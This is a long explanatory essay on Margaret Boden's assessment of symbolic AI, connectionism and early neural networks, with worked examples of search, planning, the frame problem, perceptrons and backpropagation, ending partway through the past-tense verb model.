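# Margaret Boden's assessment of symbolic AI, connectionism and deep learning

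## Who Boden was and how she judged AI

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British cognitive scientist who spent about sixty years asking what artificial intelligence can do and what it reveals about minds. She assessed symbolic AI, connectionism and deep learning without committing herself to any of them. Early programs mostly manipulated explicit symbols by rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. In the 1980s many researchers turned to connectionism, which builds networks of simple units joined by weighted links. Deep learning, which uses such networks with many layers, has dominated since about 2012.

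Margaret Boden took degrees in medicine and philosophy at Cambridge, taught philosophy at Birmingham for three years, studied psychology at Harvard, and in 1965 took a post at Sussex, where she stayed, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025). She had meant to become a psychiatrist. At Harvard she came across *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, in which George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram applied ideas from computing to psychology as a whole. She later wrote that the book changed her life, as Steve Torrance recalls in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*. At Sussex she helped to start a Cognitive Studies Programme in the early 1970s, and in 1987 she became founding dean of the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences that grew out of it. Her *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) drew many readers into the field. She told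 the British Academy Review in 2018 that *Mind as Machine* (2006), her two-volume history of cognitive science, captured her life's work. Her handbook chapter *GOFAI* (2014) covers symbolic AI and takes its title from John Haugeland's 1985 label, "Good Old-Fashioned AI". *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) surveys the whole field for general readers, and *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction* (2018) has largely the same text. She died on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

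Boden assessed AI but did not build it. In the Cognitive Science Society tributes, Mike Sharples, a former Sussex colleague, remembers an email in which she said she could not comment on "any of the technical stuff". Phil Husbands, who worked on evolutionary algorithms, remembers her making him go through every equation on his blackboard again in plain English. Her opinions about what a method explains therefore probably deserve more weight than her forecasts of what engineers would get it to do.

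### Two aims

Boden thought one had to say what a program was for before judging whether it had succeeded. In the 2014 chapter, she distinguishes technological AI, which tries to build useful computer systems, from psychological AI, which tries to develop explanatory theories of mind. The two differ in motive but not in technique, since researchers in both use all of the field's methods. Some researchers in psychological AI also hope to build machines that are genuinely intelligent. This is "strong" AI, a term the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980 to attack the idea. He and Boden argued about minds and machines on British television in 1984.

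A method can succeed as technology and still fail as a theory of how people think. In her 2018 interview with the British Academy Review, Boden gave the example of programs that write newspaper reports of football matches. They worked as technology, because newspapers could print the results. By her account, they used canned phrases or picked words that tend to appear together in human prose. A human reporter watching David Beckham score from inside his own half, as he did in 1996, sees at once that the goal is extraordinary, which takes knowledge of how football normally goes, and then looks for words to match it. A program that fills in stock phrases is not a theory of how people do either of those things.

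The details of that example are dated, since current language models can write about an unusual goal without stock phrases. But the distinction still holds, because even a superb description would not by itself show whether the model produced it in anything like the way a person does.

One method can also serve both aims of AI, building capable programs and explaining human thought. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of symbolic AI, published a paper on chess programs in IBM's research journal and a theory of human problem-solving in *Psychological Review*. Boden lists both papers in her chapter's bibliography. The underlying ideas overlapped heavily, but the two projects needed different evidence. A chess program has to play well, whereas a theory of human problem-solving has to account for the mistakes people make, so a program that never blundered would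 count against it.

Boden did not think the two aims could stay separate forever. In chapter 1 of *AI: Its Nature and Future*, she grants that many AI researchers care only about efficiency, not how minds work. She then argues that general-purpose AI will need a deep understanding of how minds are organised as information-processing systems. This prediction about engineering does not follow from the distinction between the two aims, because engineers might build general intelligence without psychologists learning much from it.

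### Virtual machines

Boden's account of what psychologists could hope to learn from computers also depends on the idea of a virtual machine. She used this term for the information-processing system that a programmer has in mind when writing a program, and that users have in mind when running it. It is distinct from the hardware.

In the same chapter, she uses an orchestra as a comparison. The instruments must obey the laws of physics to produce music, but the audience doesn't think about wood, gut and vibrating air, and pays little attention even to single notes. Listeners follow melodies, harmonies, themes and variations. A description of the concert in those terms is accurate, and for most purposes it is the one people want. Computers can also be described at different levels. When someone moves a paragraph in a word processor, the chip is switching voltages. A neural network can run on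 an ordinary computer that carries out one instruction at a time, although the network's designer thinks of thousands of units working at once.

A virtual machine has effects in the world, such as a printed letter or a moving robot arm, so "virtual" here does not mean imaginary. Boden thought a mind was a large set of virtual machines working together, which the brain implements. This is why she thought a program could be a theory of some part of mental life without physically resembling a brain.

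Boden therefore thought that more computing power achieves little until somebody has defined a virtual machine able to use it. A faster computer runs the same virtual machine faster. If a program plays a game by searching through possible moves and cannot represent a plan, a computer a thousand times as fast will let it examine far more moves, but it still won't have any plans. Boden accepted that some virtual machines need big, fast computers to run at all. She thought neuroscience was in a similar position, because knowing more about neurons helps only if one also knows what information-processing they carry out.

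The transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models rest, was a new virtual machine by Boden's definition, so it supports her claim that breakthroughs need new virtual machines. But much of the later improvement came from running broadly similar designs at a much larger scale, with more data and hardware. Her claim is therefore a poor guide to how much one good virtual machine will yield when scaled up.

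A deeper objection is to the orchestra comparison itself, which works because one can separate the music from the instruments, at least in thought. Philip Ball, in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious* (2026), reports a talk that the neuroscientist Anil Seth gave in July 2026 at a Sussex conference, which followed a symposium in Boden's memory. Seth attacked functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system's parts are organised and not on what they are made of. He argued that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are, because living things actively maintain themselves and have something at stake in doing so. Another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell, raised a caveat that seems right: neurons and silicon differ in countless details, but somebody still has to say which differences matter.

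The talk was about consciousness, where the objection is strongest. It is much weaker against the claim that a program can model planning or memory. Boden was herself cautious about the larger question. In chapter 6 of her 2016 book, she takes seriously the possibility that mind requires life and that life requires metabolism, in the strong sense of a body using energy to build and maintain itself. Computers use energy, but not to build and maintain themselves. If mind does require metabolism in this sense, strong AI fails, but psychological AI in the modest sense is largely unaffected.

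### Five types of AI

Since a virtual machine can take many forms, Boden saw no reason to expect one form to suit every purpose. People sometimes use "AI" to mean symbolic AI alone, which Boden in 2014 flatly calls a mistake. Chapter 1 of the 2016 book distinguishes five major types:

- Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols according to rules.
- Artificial neural networks pass signals between many simple units, and learn by adjusting the weights on the links.
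- Evolutionary programming makes random changes to a population of programs, keeps those that do best at a task, and repeats the process over many generations.
- Cellular automata are grids of cells, each of which changes its state by a simple rule that depends on its neighbours.
- Dynamical systems are sets of quantities that change continuously and affect one another, usually in ways that researchers describe with differential equations.

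The last three will look odd to a reader who knows AI from chatbots. They reflect Boden's interest in living things, which went back at least to 1951, when as a teenager she saw Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" at the Festival of Britain. These were small wheeled machines with simple sensors and a few electronic neurons that Walter had built to understand animal life. Boden counted most research on artificial life as part of AI, though many of its researchers preferred not to be associated with AI.

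In her view, each type of AI suits some questions better than others. Symbolic AI is good for modelling planning and reasoning, and neural networks for recognising patterns, learning, and modelling aspects of the brain. Evolutionary programming helps explain biological evolution, while cellular automata and dynamical systems can model how an organism develops from an embryo. But symbolic programs can also learn, particularly with the help of statistics, and researchers can combine types. One of her examples came from Sussex, where Inman Harvey, Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved neural networks to control a robot that used a cardboard triangle as a landmark. They chose the task and the scoring, and the networks' wiring evolved.

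Boden concluded that science will need all five types of AI, and probably others not yet invented, to understand the whole range of mental life. Pluralism of this sort is easy to accept but hard to test. It is a substantive claim only when it implies that a particular method cannot do a particular job, and Boden named such limits for each of the leading methods.

### What she required of general intelligence

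Boden measured these approaches against the goal of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Chapter 2 of *AI: Its Nature and Future* describes what the field's pioneers had hoped for, and she held later systems to the same standard. An AGI would need each human capacity, such as vision, language, reasoning or learning, across its full range of challenges. A program that labels photographs has only part of vision, and one that proves theorems has only part of reasoning. The capacities must also work together when the situation calls for it. For example, the reporter at the Beckham goal had to combine seeing, knowing about football and finding words within seconds, with each informing the others.

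Boden also thought that a general intelligence would need motivation and emotion as well as cognition, as human intelligence does, though engineers often leave this requirement out. In chapter 3, she argues that a creature with many goals, limited time and a changing environment must keep deciding which goal comes first, when to drop one task for another, and what deserves its attention. People rely on emotions for much of this control.

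She illustrates the point with a program from the research group of Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who had been her colleague at Sussex. It simulates a nursemaid alone with several babies. She has to feed them, keep them from falling into ditches and carry them to first aid if they fall in. These motives compete, so if one baby strays towards a ditch while another is feeding, something has to interrupt the feeding. The result is a functional counterpart of anxiety, a disturbance in the control of action that can occur whether or not anything feels anxious. Boden's standard requires emotion in this functional sense. She treated conscious feeling as a separate, unsettled question.

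This is stricter than many definitions of AGI now in use. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both.

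The two standards are fairly close on Boden's first requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues want breadth, and a zero for memory is the sort of gap she would have pointed to. They ask for less on integration. Some single tests call for several abilities at once, such as answering questions about a long video, but the total is a sum of ten separate scores. They ask for nearly nothing on her third requirement. The reasoning tests include working out what other people think and want, but none of the ten abilities is having wants of one's own or managing them when they conflict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that definitions of this kind exclude autonomous agency and never specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

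Other recent definitions are similar. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), writing for Google DeepMind, also divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and rejects the Hassabis definition, and its two objections also bear on Boden's standard. The first is that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so AI should not be measured against human abilities. The paper prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The second is that a definition nobody can measure is barely a definition. This applies to Boden because she offered no tests and no threshold, so two people could apply her standard to the same system and disagree. The first objection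 is weaker against her because she wanted AI to explain minds, and for that purpose the range of human abilities is what needs explaining, however parochial it may be.

The standards differ most in practice on a system that performs brilliantly on request but otherwise has no aims. It might score 100% on the psychometric test, but Boden would have called it incomplete, and in 2018 she thought every existing machine was incomplete in this way. When the British Academy Review asked her whether robots would take over, she replied that they would not be intelligent enough and would not want to: "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do."

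## Symbolic AI: what she credited and where she said it breaks

In 2014, Boden warned against equating symbolic AI (GOFAI) with the whole field, and her warning applies to the field's history as well as its present. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons in 1943, years before anyone wrote a symbolic AI program.

The best-known critic of symbolic AI was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued from the 1960s onwards that no set of formal rules could capture intelligence. In her annotated bibliography, Boden recommends his *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) as a well-written account of common philosophical objections, but warns that its statements about what AI has achieved are not always reliable. The warning seems fair, since Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called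 Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the day. Losing at chess doesn't refute his philosophical argument, because chess, unlike most of life, has exact rules. Boden's own complaints about symbolic AI are quite similar to his, though she took them as reasons to use other methods as well, not to give up on computational theories of mind.

### Search and heuristics

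Symbolic programs typically treat a problem as a search. The programmer specifies a starting position, the permitted moves and a test for success. The search space is every position reachable by those moves, and the program has to find a path to a position that passes the test.

Search spaces grow very quickly. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. To look eight moves ahead, four by each side, a program that tries everything must examine 35^8 lines of play, or about 2.3 trillion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about three hours to choose one move this way. A machine a thousand times as fast could search just under two moves further in the same time.

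Programmers therefore use heuristics, rules that direct the search towards some possibilities and away from others. One of Boden's examples in chapter 2 of *AI: Its Nature and Future* is "protect your queen", which is good advice in most chess games, but a program that always obeyed it would never find a winning queen sacrifice. She also points out that some shortcuts have a mathematical guarantee.

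Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, has such a guarantee. Suppose a program has found one move that leads to an even position at worst. It then finds that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a rook. It can drop the second move without examining any other reply, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. The program makes the same choice it would have made if it had searched everything.

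The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, a search eight moves deep needs only 35^4 + 35^4 − 1 positions, about 3 million, which Deep Blue could have examined in a sixtieth of a second. If it always tries the worst first, it saves nothing. A program can't know the best move before it has searched, so it guesses, for instance by trying captures early. A bad guess here slows the search but never changes the answer. It does more harm when a program uses a rule of thumb to discard moves permanently.

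The times of three hours and a sixtieth of a second are for the same hardware. Boden had this sort of case in mind when she played down raw computing power, though Deep Blue needed its special chips as well as its pruning.

### Planning and rules

A chess program searches forwards from the current position, while many planning programs work backwards from a goal. The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1959, compared the current situation with the desired one, picked an action that would reduce the difference, and checked whether that action was possible. If it wasn't, the program made enabling the action a sub-goal and repeated the procedure on that.

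A planner of this type needs a list of actions, the preconditions of each, and heuristics for deciding what to do first. Boden compares it to packing for a holiday, where one may have to buy sun cream before packing it, and may want to pack the clothes last so that they don't crease. Planning at a general level also reduces the search, since someone who has decided to go by train doesn't have to consider airport parking. Because each action serves a sub-goal, the user can trace why the program selected it, which Boden considered an important advantage.

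Early planning programs tended to work on each sub-goal separately. A puzzle with toy blocks, known as the Sussman anomaly, shows why this fails. Block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C aside and puts A on B, but must then take A off again to move B. If it starts with "B on C", it buries A under both other blocks. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B, and a planner finds it only by considering both sub-goals together.

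Other symbolic programs contain no explicit plan. They consist of separate IF–THEN rules, each of which acts whenever its condition holds. Boden uses the example of leaving a room, which one could write as follows:

1. IF the goal is to leave the room and the door is open, THEN walk through it.
2. IF the goal is to leave the room and the door is shut, THEN set the goal of opening the door.
3. IF the goal is to open the door and the hand is not on the handle, THEN set the goal of grasping the handle.
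4. IF the goal is to grasp the handle and the handle is within reach, THEN grasp it.
5. IF the goal is to open the door and the hand is on the handle, THEN turn it and pull.

If the door is shut, rule 2 acts first, followed by 3, 4, 5 and finally 1. The rules' conditions determine this order, not a sequence written into the program, so the robot would still leave the room if someone shuffled the list. If the door were already open, the robot would go straight to rule 1. Some rules only change the program's memory, by setting a goal, while others move the arm.

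Such programs are easy to extend, at least at first. A programmer can add a rule, such as looking for a key when the door is locked, without rewriting the rest. When two rules apply at once, the program can favour the more specific one. In Boden's example, a rule for cooking roast beef with Yorkshire pudding takes precedence over one for cooking roast beef.

Expert systems, programs that advise on a specialised subject, showed how much a few hundred rules could do. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, recommended treatment for bacterial infections. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge prescriptions for ten meningitis cases without knowing which came from a computer. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford medical faculty members. That was an impressive result on a narrow task, but hospitals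 never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

### How rules break

Boden's first complaint about such programs was that they are brittle. Rule 5 above fails on a door that opens with a push. A person would push it without much thought, but the robot has no rule for pushing and will keep pulling. An encyclopedia entry posted on NowComment, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same weakness in symbolic programs, which often produce nonsense when their information is incomplete or partly contradictory and cope with imperfections in the data only if a programmer foresaw them. By the same account, symbolic AI works best on problems that somebody can define precisely and explicitly. This fits MYCIN's record fairly well, since the doctors had already described each patient by answering the program's questions.

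Large collections of rules also tend to become inconsistent. With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and with 10,000 there are about 50 million. Checking every pair isn't enough, because three rules can contradict one another when no two of them do. In classical logic, anything follows from a single contradiction. Practical systems avoid that extreme, but the ten-thousandth rule is still much harder to add safely than the hundredth.

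Boden's complaint about logic itself is that people often withdraw conclusions when they learn more, but in classical logic new premises never remove an old conclusion. If "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" prove that Tweety flies, they still prove it after someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Researchers responded with non-monotonic logics, which allow default rules such as "birds fly unless there is reason to think otherwise." This works for penguins, but someone has to write down what would count as a reason, and according to NowComment's entry, programmers still had to foresee the general nature of the new evidence.

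### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, in a paper on how a program could use logic to reason about actions. They tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up their number and calling. To complete the proof, they had to add the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

In the formal system they were using, nothing stays the same unless an axiom guarantees it. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, gives the example of a lamp. One axiom states that pressing the switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and another that selling the lamp changes who owns it. The program also needs axioms stating that pressing the switch doesn't change the owner and that selling the lamp doesn't turn it off. With n actions and m facts, it may need as many as n × m such axioms. For 100 actions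 and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to think of writing down.

The natural remedy is to assume by default that facts persist unless something changes them. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a problem with this, called the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies. But its only rule is to assume as little unexplained change as possible, and that rule equally allows the conclusion that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Logicians later found ways around this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

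Boden used the term more broadly. In her 2016 book, it refers to the problem that programs lack a human sense of what is relevant. Knowing every consequence of every action would avoid the problem, but this is possible only in some technical fields, not in ordinary life. She gives the example of a man of 20 who can pick ten pounds of blackberries in an hour and a woman of 18 who can pick eight, and asks how much they will pick if they go together. The arithmetic gives 18 pounds, but Boden says they might pick more, because they are both showing off, or more likely much less. Readers see why at once, but they would struggle to list in advance everything they know about young people and trips to the countryside that might be relevant to the answer.

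No solution to the Yale shooting problem helps with the blackberry example. The example does not involve listing what an action leaves unchanged, so Boden was stretching the term "frame problem" a long way. Lormand complains that philosophers use the term for objections only superficially related to the original problem, and he has a point about the name. The difficulty with relevance is real whatever it is called, but the logicians' success with the narrower problem is no evidence for or against a solution to the wider one.

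In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to avoid this problem by building robots that did not reason. They reacted directly to cues around them, much as insects do, so they needed no internal model of the world to keep up to date. Boden saw an early form of this idea within symbolic AI itself. In her bibliography she credits it to Herbert Simon, who observed in 1969 that the complexity of an ant's winding path across a beach comes mostly from the beach. Reacting works well for walking over rough ground, but it is much less promising for choosing a pension, because the things a person must consider are not present in their surroundings.

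### CYC

CYC is the best test of whether more rules could have overcome these troubles. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 because he thought a lack of common sense made expert systems brittle. His usual example was a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car. His team set out to write down by hand the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people stop buying things when they die.

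In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 CYC contained some 24.5 million assertions, roughly a hundred times as many, though the comparison is a little unfair because the assertions include facts as well as rules. The system had still not become generally intelligent, and there was no obvious point at which the list would be complete.

The project dealt with inconsistency by dividing its knowledge into "microtheories", each internally consistent. Dracula can be a vampire in the microtheory for the novel, while vampires do not exist in the one for everyday life. This is sensible engineering, but the program then has to pick the right microtheory for the question, which brings back the problem of relevance.

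CYC found paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers query patient records. This suggests that hand-written common sense can be useful. But a well-funded team worked on CYC for decades, and language models later learned a great deal of common sense from text without anyone writing the rules. That makes it hard to believe that symbolic AI only ever needed a few more years of writing rules to reach general intelligence.

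### Did GOFAI fail?

Boden nonetheless denied that symbolic AI had failed. In Oxford University Press's *On deep learning, artificial neural networks, artificial life, and good old-fashioned AI*, an interview from around the time of her 2016 book, she lists ideas pioneered by symbolic AI that were still crucial to the field. They include heuristics, planning, default reasoning, knowledge representation and blackboard architectures, in which several specialist programs work on a problem by reading from and writing to a shared memory.

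Planners were her main evidence. Early planners assumed a world that was finite, fully observable and predictable, and that only their own actions could change. According to Boden, modern planners make none of these assumptions. They can detect that one sub-plan will undo another and combine the two, and they can monitor events and revise the plan while carrying it out. Manufacturers, retailers and armed forces used them. She adds that the US Department of Defense, for decades the main funder of AI research, said that AI planning had saved more on logistics in the first Iraq war than the department had ever invested in the field. The department had an interest in saying so, so the comparison needs some caution, but it suggests that the planners were of real practical use.

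The only true failure Boden admits is that the pioneers did not achieve general intelligence. This is too generous, because symbolic AI also failed at particular jobs that people tried hard to do with it. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, write that it succeeded in formal domains like chess, where the state of the world is discrete and a program has direct access to it, but that the hope of running real robots by theorem-proving "never really materialized". A robot has to work out the state of the world from noisy cameras. Robotics and AI then developed largely apart, and met mainly where a robot needed complex high-level plans. Speech recognition and machine translation also moved to statistical and later neural methods. Boden could easily have accepted these failures, since she thought different methods suited different jobs.

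McDermott, the co-discoverer of the Yale shooting problem, objected to the label itself. In *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)* (2015), he argued that GOFAI was a myth and that Haugeland's account of it was incoherent. Haugeland had defined GOFAI by two claims about people: that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, and that such thinking amounts to automatic symbol manipulation inside us. Many AI researchers did not need to believe either claim. McDermott himself led the group that designed PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, in 1998. Someone can use PDDL to schedule deliveries without holding any view about how people think.

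The objection is weaker against Boden, who used GOFAI to name a method and kept technological and psychological aims apart. But even as a method, GOFAI has no sharp boundary. MYCIN attached numerical degrees of certainty to its conclusions, and Deep Blue judged positions by adding up weighted scores. The question of whether GOFAI failed therefore has no single answer. Few people defend Haugeland's theory of mind in its full form, hand-coded common sense did badly, and search did very well. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still uses alpha-beta pruning, although a small neural network has scored the positions since 2020.

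Proof checking is probably the clearest example of a task for which nobody wants to replace symbolic methods. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks each step against fixed rules of inference. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A neural network proposed steps, and Lean accepted or rejected them. Brittleness is useful here because a proof with one bad step should fail. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what somebody intended to ask, and in 2024 people still translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand.

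## Connectionism and its quarrel with symbolic AI

Unlike a proof checker, which should reject anything imperfect, people mostly have to work with imperfect information, as when they recognise faces in poor light or follow sentences they have half heard. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) by noting that people are neither quicker nor more precise than computers, yet are far better at perceiving objects in natural scenes and understanding language. They argued that this is because brains compute in a different way, with many simple units working at once. Parallel distributed processing, or PDP, was an attempt to build models that do the same.

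### How a PDP network works

Each unit in a network multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of the link that carries it, adds up the results, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. A positive weight makes the receiving unit more likely to turn on, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Designers usually arrange the units in layers. Input units respond to features of what the network is shown, and output units give the answer. Between them are hidden units, which have no direct contact with the outside world.

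In some networks signals travel in one direction only, so a single pass produces the answer. In others, units also affect their neighbours and the layers before them. These networks have to settle, meaning the units keep recalculating until none of them changes.

A simple network might have four units that stand for barking, fetching, purring and miaowing. The link between barking and fetching has a weight of +1, as does the link between purring and miaowing. Every link between a dog feature and a cat feature has a weight of −1. Each unit adds up the weights on its links to units that are on. It turns on if the total is above zero, turns off if it is below zero, and otherwise stays as it is. If someone switches on barking alone, fetching receives +1 and turns on, while purring and miaowing receive negative totals and stay off, so the network completes the dog pattern. If someone switches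 on barking, fetching and miaowing, miaowing receives −2 and turns off, which leaves the same dog pattern.

The concept "dog" here is the pattern of activity over all four units, and no single unit stands for it. A real PDP network has many more units, and each stands for something much finer than barking, such as a patch of colour at one place in the visual field. The same unit is part of the patterns for many concepts.

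In chapter 4 of *AI: Its Nature and Future*, Boden credits PDP networks with four strengths. They learn patterns from examples instead of having them programmed in. They can make sense of partly conflicting evidence, so they don't need strict definitions. They can complete a pattern from a fragment, as a listener can recognise a tune from its first few notes. And their performance declines gradually when they are damaged. Losing a few units out of thousands changes each remaining unit's total input only slightly, whereas deleting one rule from a program for opening doors can leave a robot unable to get out of the room. This robustness depends on spreading each concept across many units, because a network with only one unit for "dog" would lose the concept if it lost that unit.

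She also named two weaknesses of networks. They are poor at precise inference, and she joked that one might answer "very probably 4" when asked for 2 + 2. They also have trouble with hierarchy, such as a sentence within a sentence or a plan made up of smaller plans, though some networks of her time could represent it to a limited degree. Symbolic programs handle both easily, which is why she thought the two methods complemented each other.

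### Exclusive-or

The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In its simplest form it has one layer of adjustable weights between input and output. The learning procedure raises the weights from the active inputs when an output unit is wrongly off and lowers them when it is wrongly on. If any set of weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one.

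For some simple tasks no such set exists. Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights from the two inputs and θ the output unit's threshold. The perceptron would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- With both inputs off, the output must be off: 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first input on, the output must be on: w₁ > θ.
- With only the second input on, the output must be on: w₂ > θ.
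- With both inputs on, the output must be off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last inequality, so no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that satisfy all the inequalities.

One hidden unit solves the problem. It has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 directly from each input, and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit.

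| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Off | 0 | Off |
| One on | Off | 1 | On |
| Both on | On | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Off |

Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers could do this, but getting a network to find such hidden units itself was hard. Rosenblatt's procedure compares each output with the correct answer, and nobody supplies a correct answer for a hidden unit.

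Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It requires units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, because the calculation depends on how much a small change would matter. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the right answer is 1. The algorithm multiplies the error of 0.4 by the slope of the unit's response, 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, to get an error signal of 0.096. Suppose also that two hidden units, each with an activity of 0.5, are linked to this output unit with weights of 0.8 and −0.4. The algorithm multiplies the signal by each weight and by each hidden unit's own slope, 0.25, to get error signals of 0.0192 and −0.0096 for the hidden units.

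The positive figure means that more activity in that hidden unit would have reduced the error, so the algorithm raises the weights from its active inputs. It lowers those weights for the unit with the negative figure. It also adjusts the weights into the output unit, and repeats the process over many examples. For exclusive-or, the hidden units usually end up doing a job like the one in the table, though nobody specified it.

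Boden thought backpropagation was unlike anything in the brain, because it sends error signals backwards along the same links that carried activity forwards. The brain has plenty of feedback connections, but each connection carries signals one way. She found artificial networks in general "too neat, too simple, too few, and too dry" to resemble brains. She pointed out that a single neuron is as computationally complex as a small computer, and that most networks leave out the brain's chemistry.

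Boden's objection to backpropagation counts against the brain using that exact algorithm, but not against it using a similar one. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn even when error signals travel back through separate connections with fixed, random weights. And by Boden's own account of virtual machines, a PDP model can explain how people learn without resembling the brain.

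### The split and the revival

Boden dated the quarrel to about 1960. Until then, the same people often worked on both neural networks and logic. Afterwards, researchers interested in life and self-organisation mostly stayed with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, while those interested in meaning and reasoning turned to symbolic programs. Network research fell on the cybernetic side. Boden thought some separation was inevitable because the two groups asked different questions and needed different mathematics. She saw less excuse for the bad temper, which she attributed to jealousy on the cybernetic side and arrogance on the symbolic side.

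Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI, had himself built a neural-network machine in 1951. In the 1960s he and Seymour Papert attacked perceptrons, and their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that simple ones could not compute some basic functions, of which exclusive-or is the smallest example. They also guessed, without proof, that networks with more layers would be sterile. Funding for network research dried up, which Boden believed they had intended. Papert later admitted that some hostility had gone into the work.

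The critique was probably not the only reason for the long delay that followed. In 1967, two years before the book appeared, Shun'ichi Amari had published a method for training multilayer networks, but few people took it up. Computers were also very slow.

The revival came in 1986 with two volumes on PDP by Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues. Many people thought the approach was completely new, including some researchers who, in Boden's view, should have known better. In 1988 the US Department of Defense, which had largely neglected networks, began to fund them. It became fashionable to say that symbolic AI had failed.

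Boden thought that symbolic researchers had dismissed networks too quickly, and that PDP enthusiasts then did the same to symbolic AI. In her 2014 bibliography, she describes *The Artificial Intelligence Debate* (1988), a collection edited by Stephen Graubard, as an attack on symbolic AI that underestimates its target and overestimates connectionism. She considers it a good example of a common view outside the field. Her essay *Horses of a different color* (1991) opened a volume on philosophy and connectionism that Rumelhart co-edited.

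Graubard's collection was not entirely one-sided. It included *One AI or Many?*, in which Papert accuses both camps of supposing that if one mechanism is central to many kinds of thinking, naming it explains them all. He wanted AI to account for the differences between falling in love and playing chess as well as for what they share. This is quite close to Boden's pluralism, although she blamed him for depriving connectionism of support.

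### The past tense

The argument became most detailed over the past tense of English verbs. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. Psychologists had taken "goed" as evidence that the child had learned a rule, since few adults say it for a child to copy. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce this sequence in a network with no explicit rules.

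Their network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features of neighbouring sounds. The network was one of the most celebrated models of the 1986 revival, but it was essentially a perceptron, since it had no hidden units and learned by Rosenblatt's procedure.

They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the set ten times. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs. After the others were added, it began to favour forms like "gived", and for about twenty rounds these were stronger than the correct ones. It then gradually recovered. The network used the same weights for every verb, so hundreds of regular examples pushed them towards adding "-ed". The corrections for irregular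 verbs accumulated enough to matter only once the network made few errors on regular ones.

They then tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. Its responses included "wept" and "clung". For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only strong response. Some of its errors were very odd, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail".

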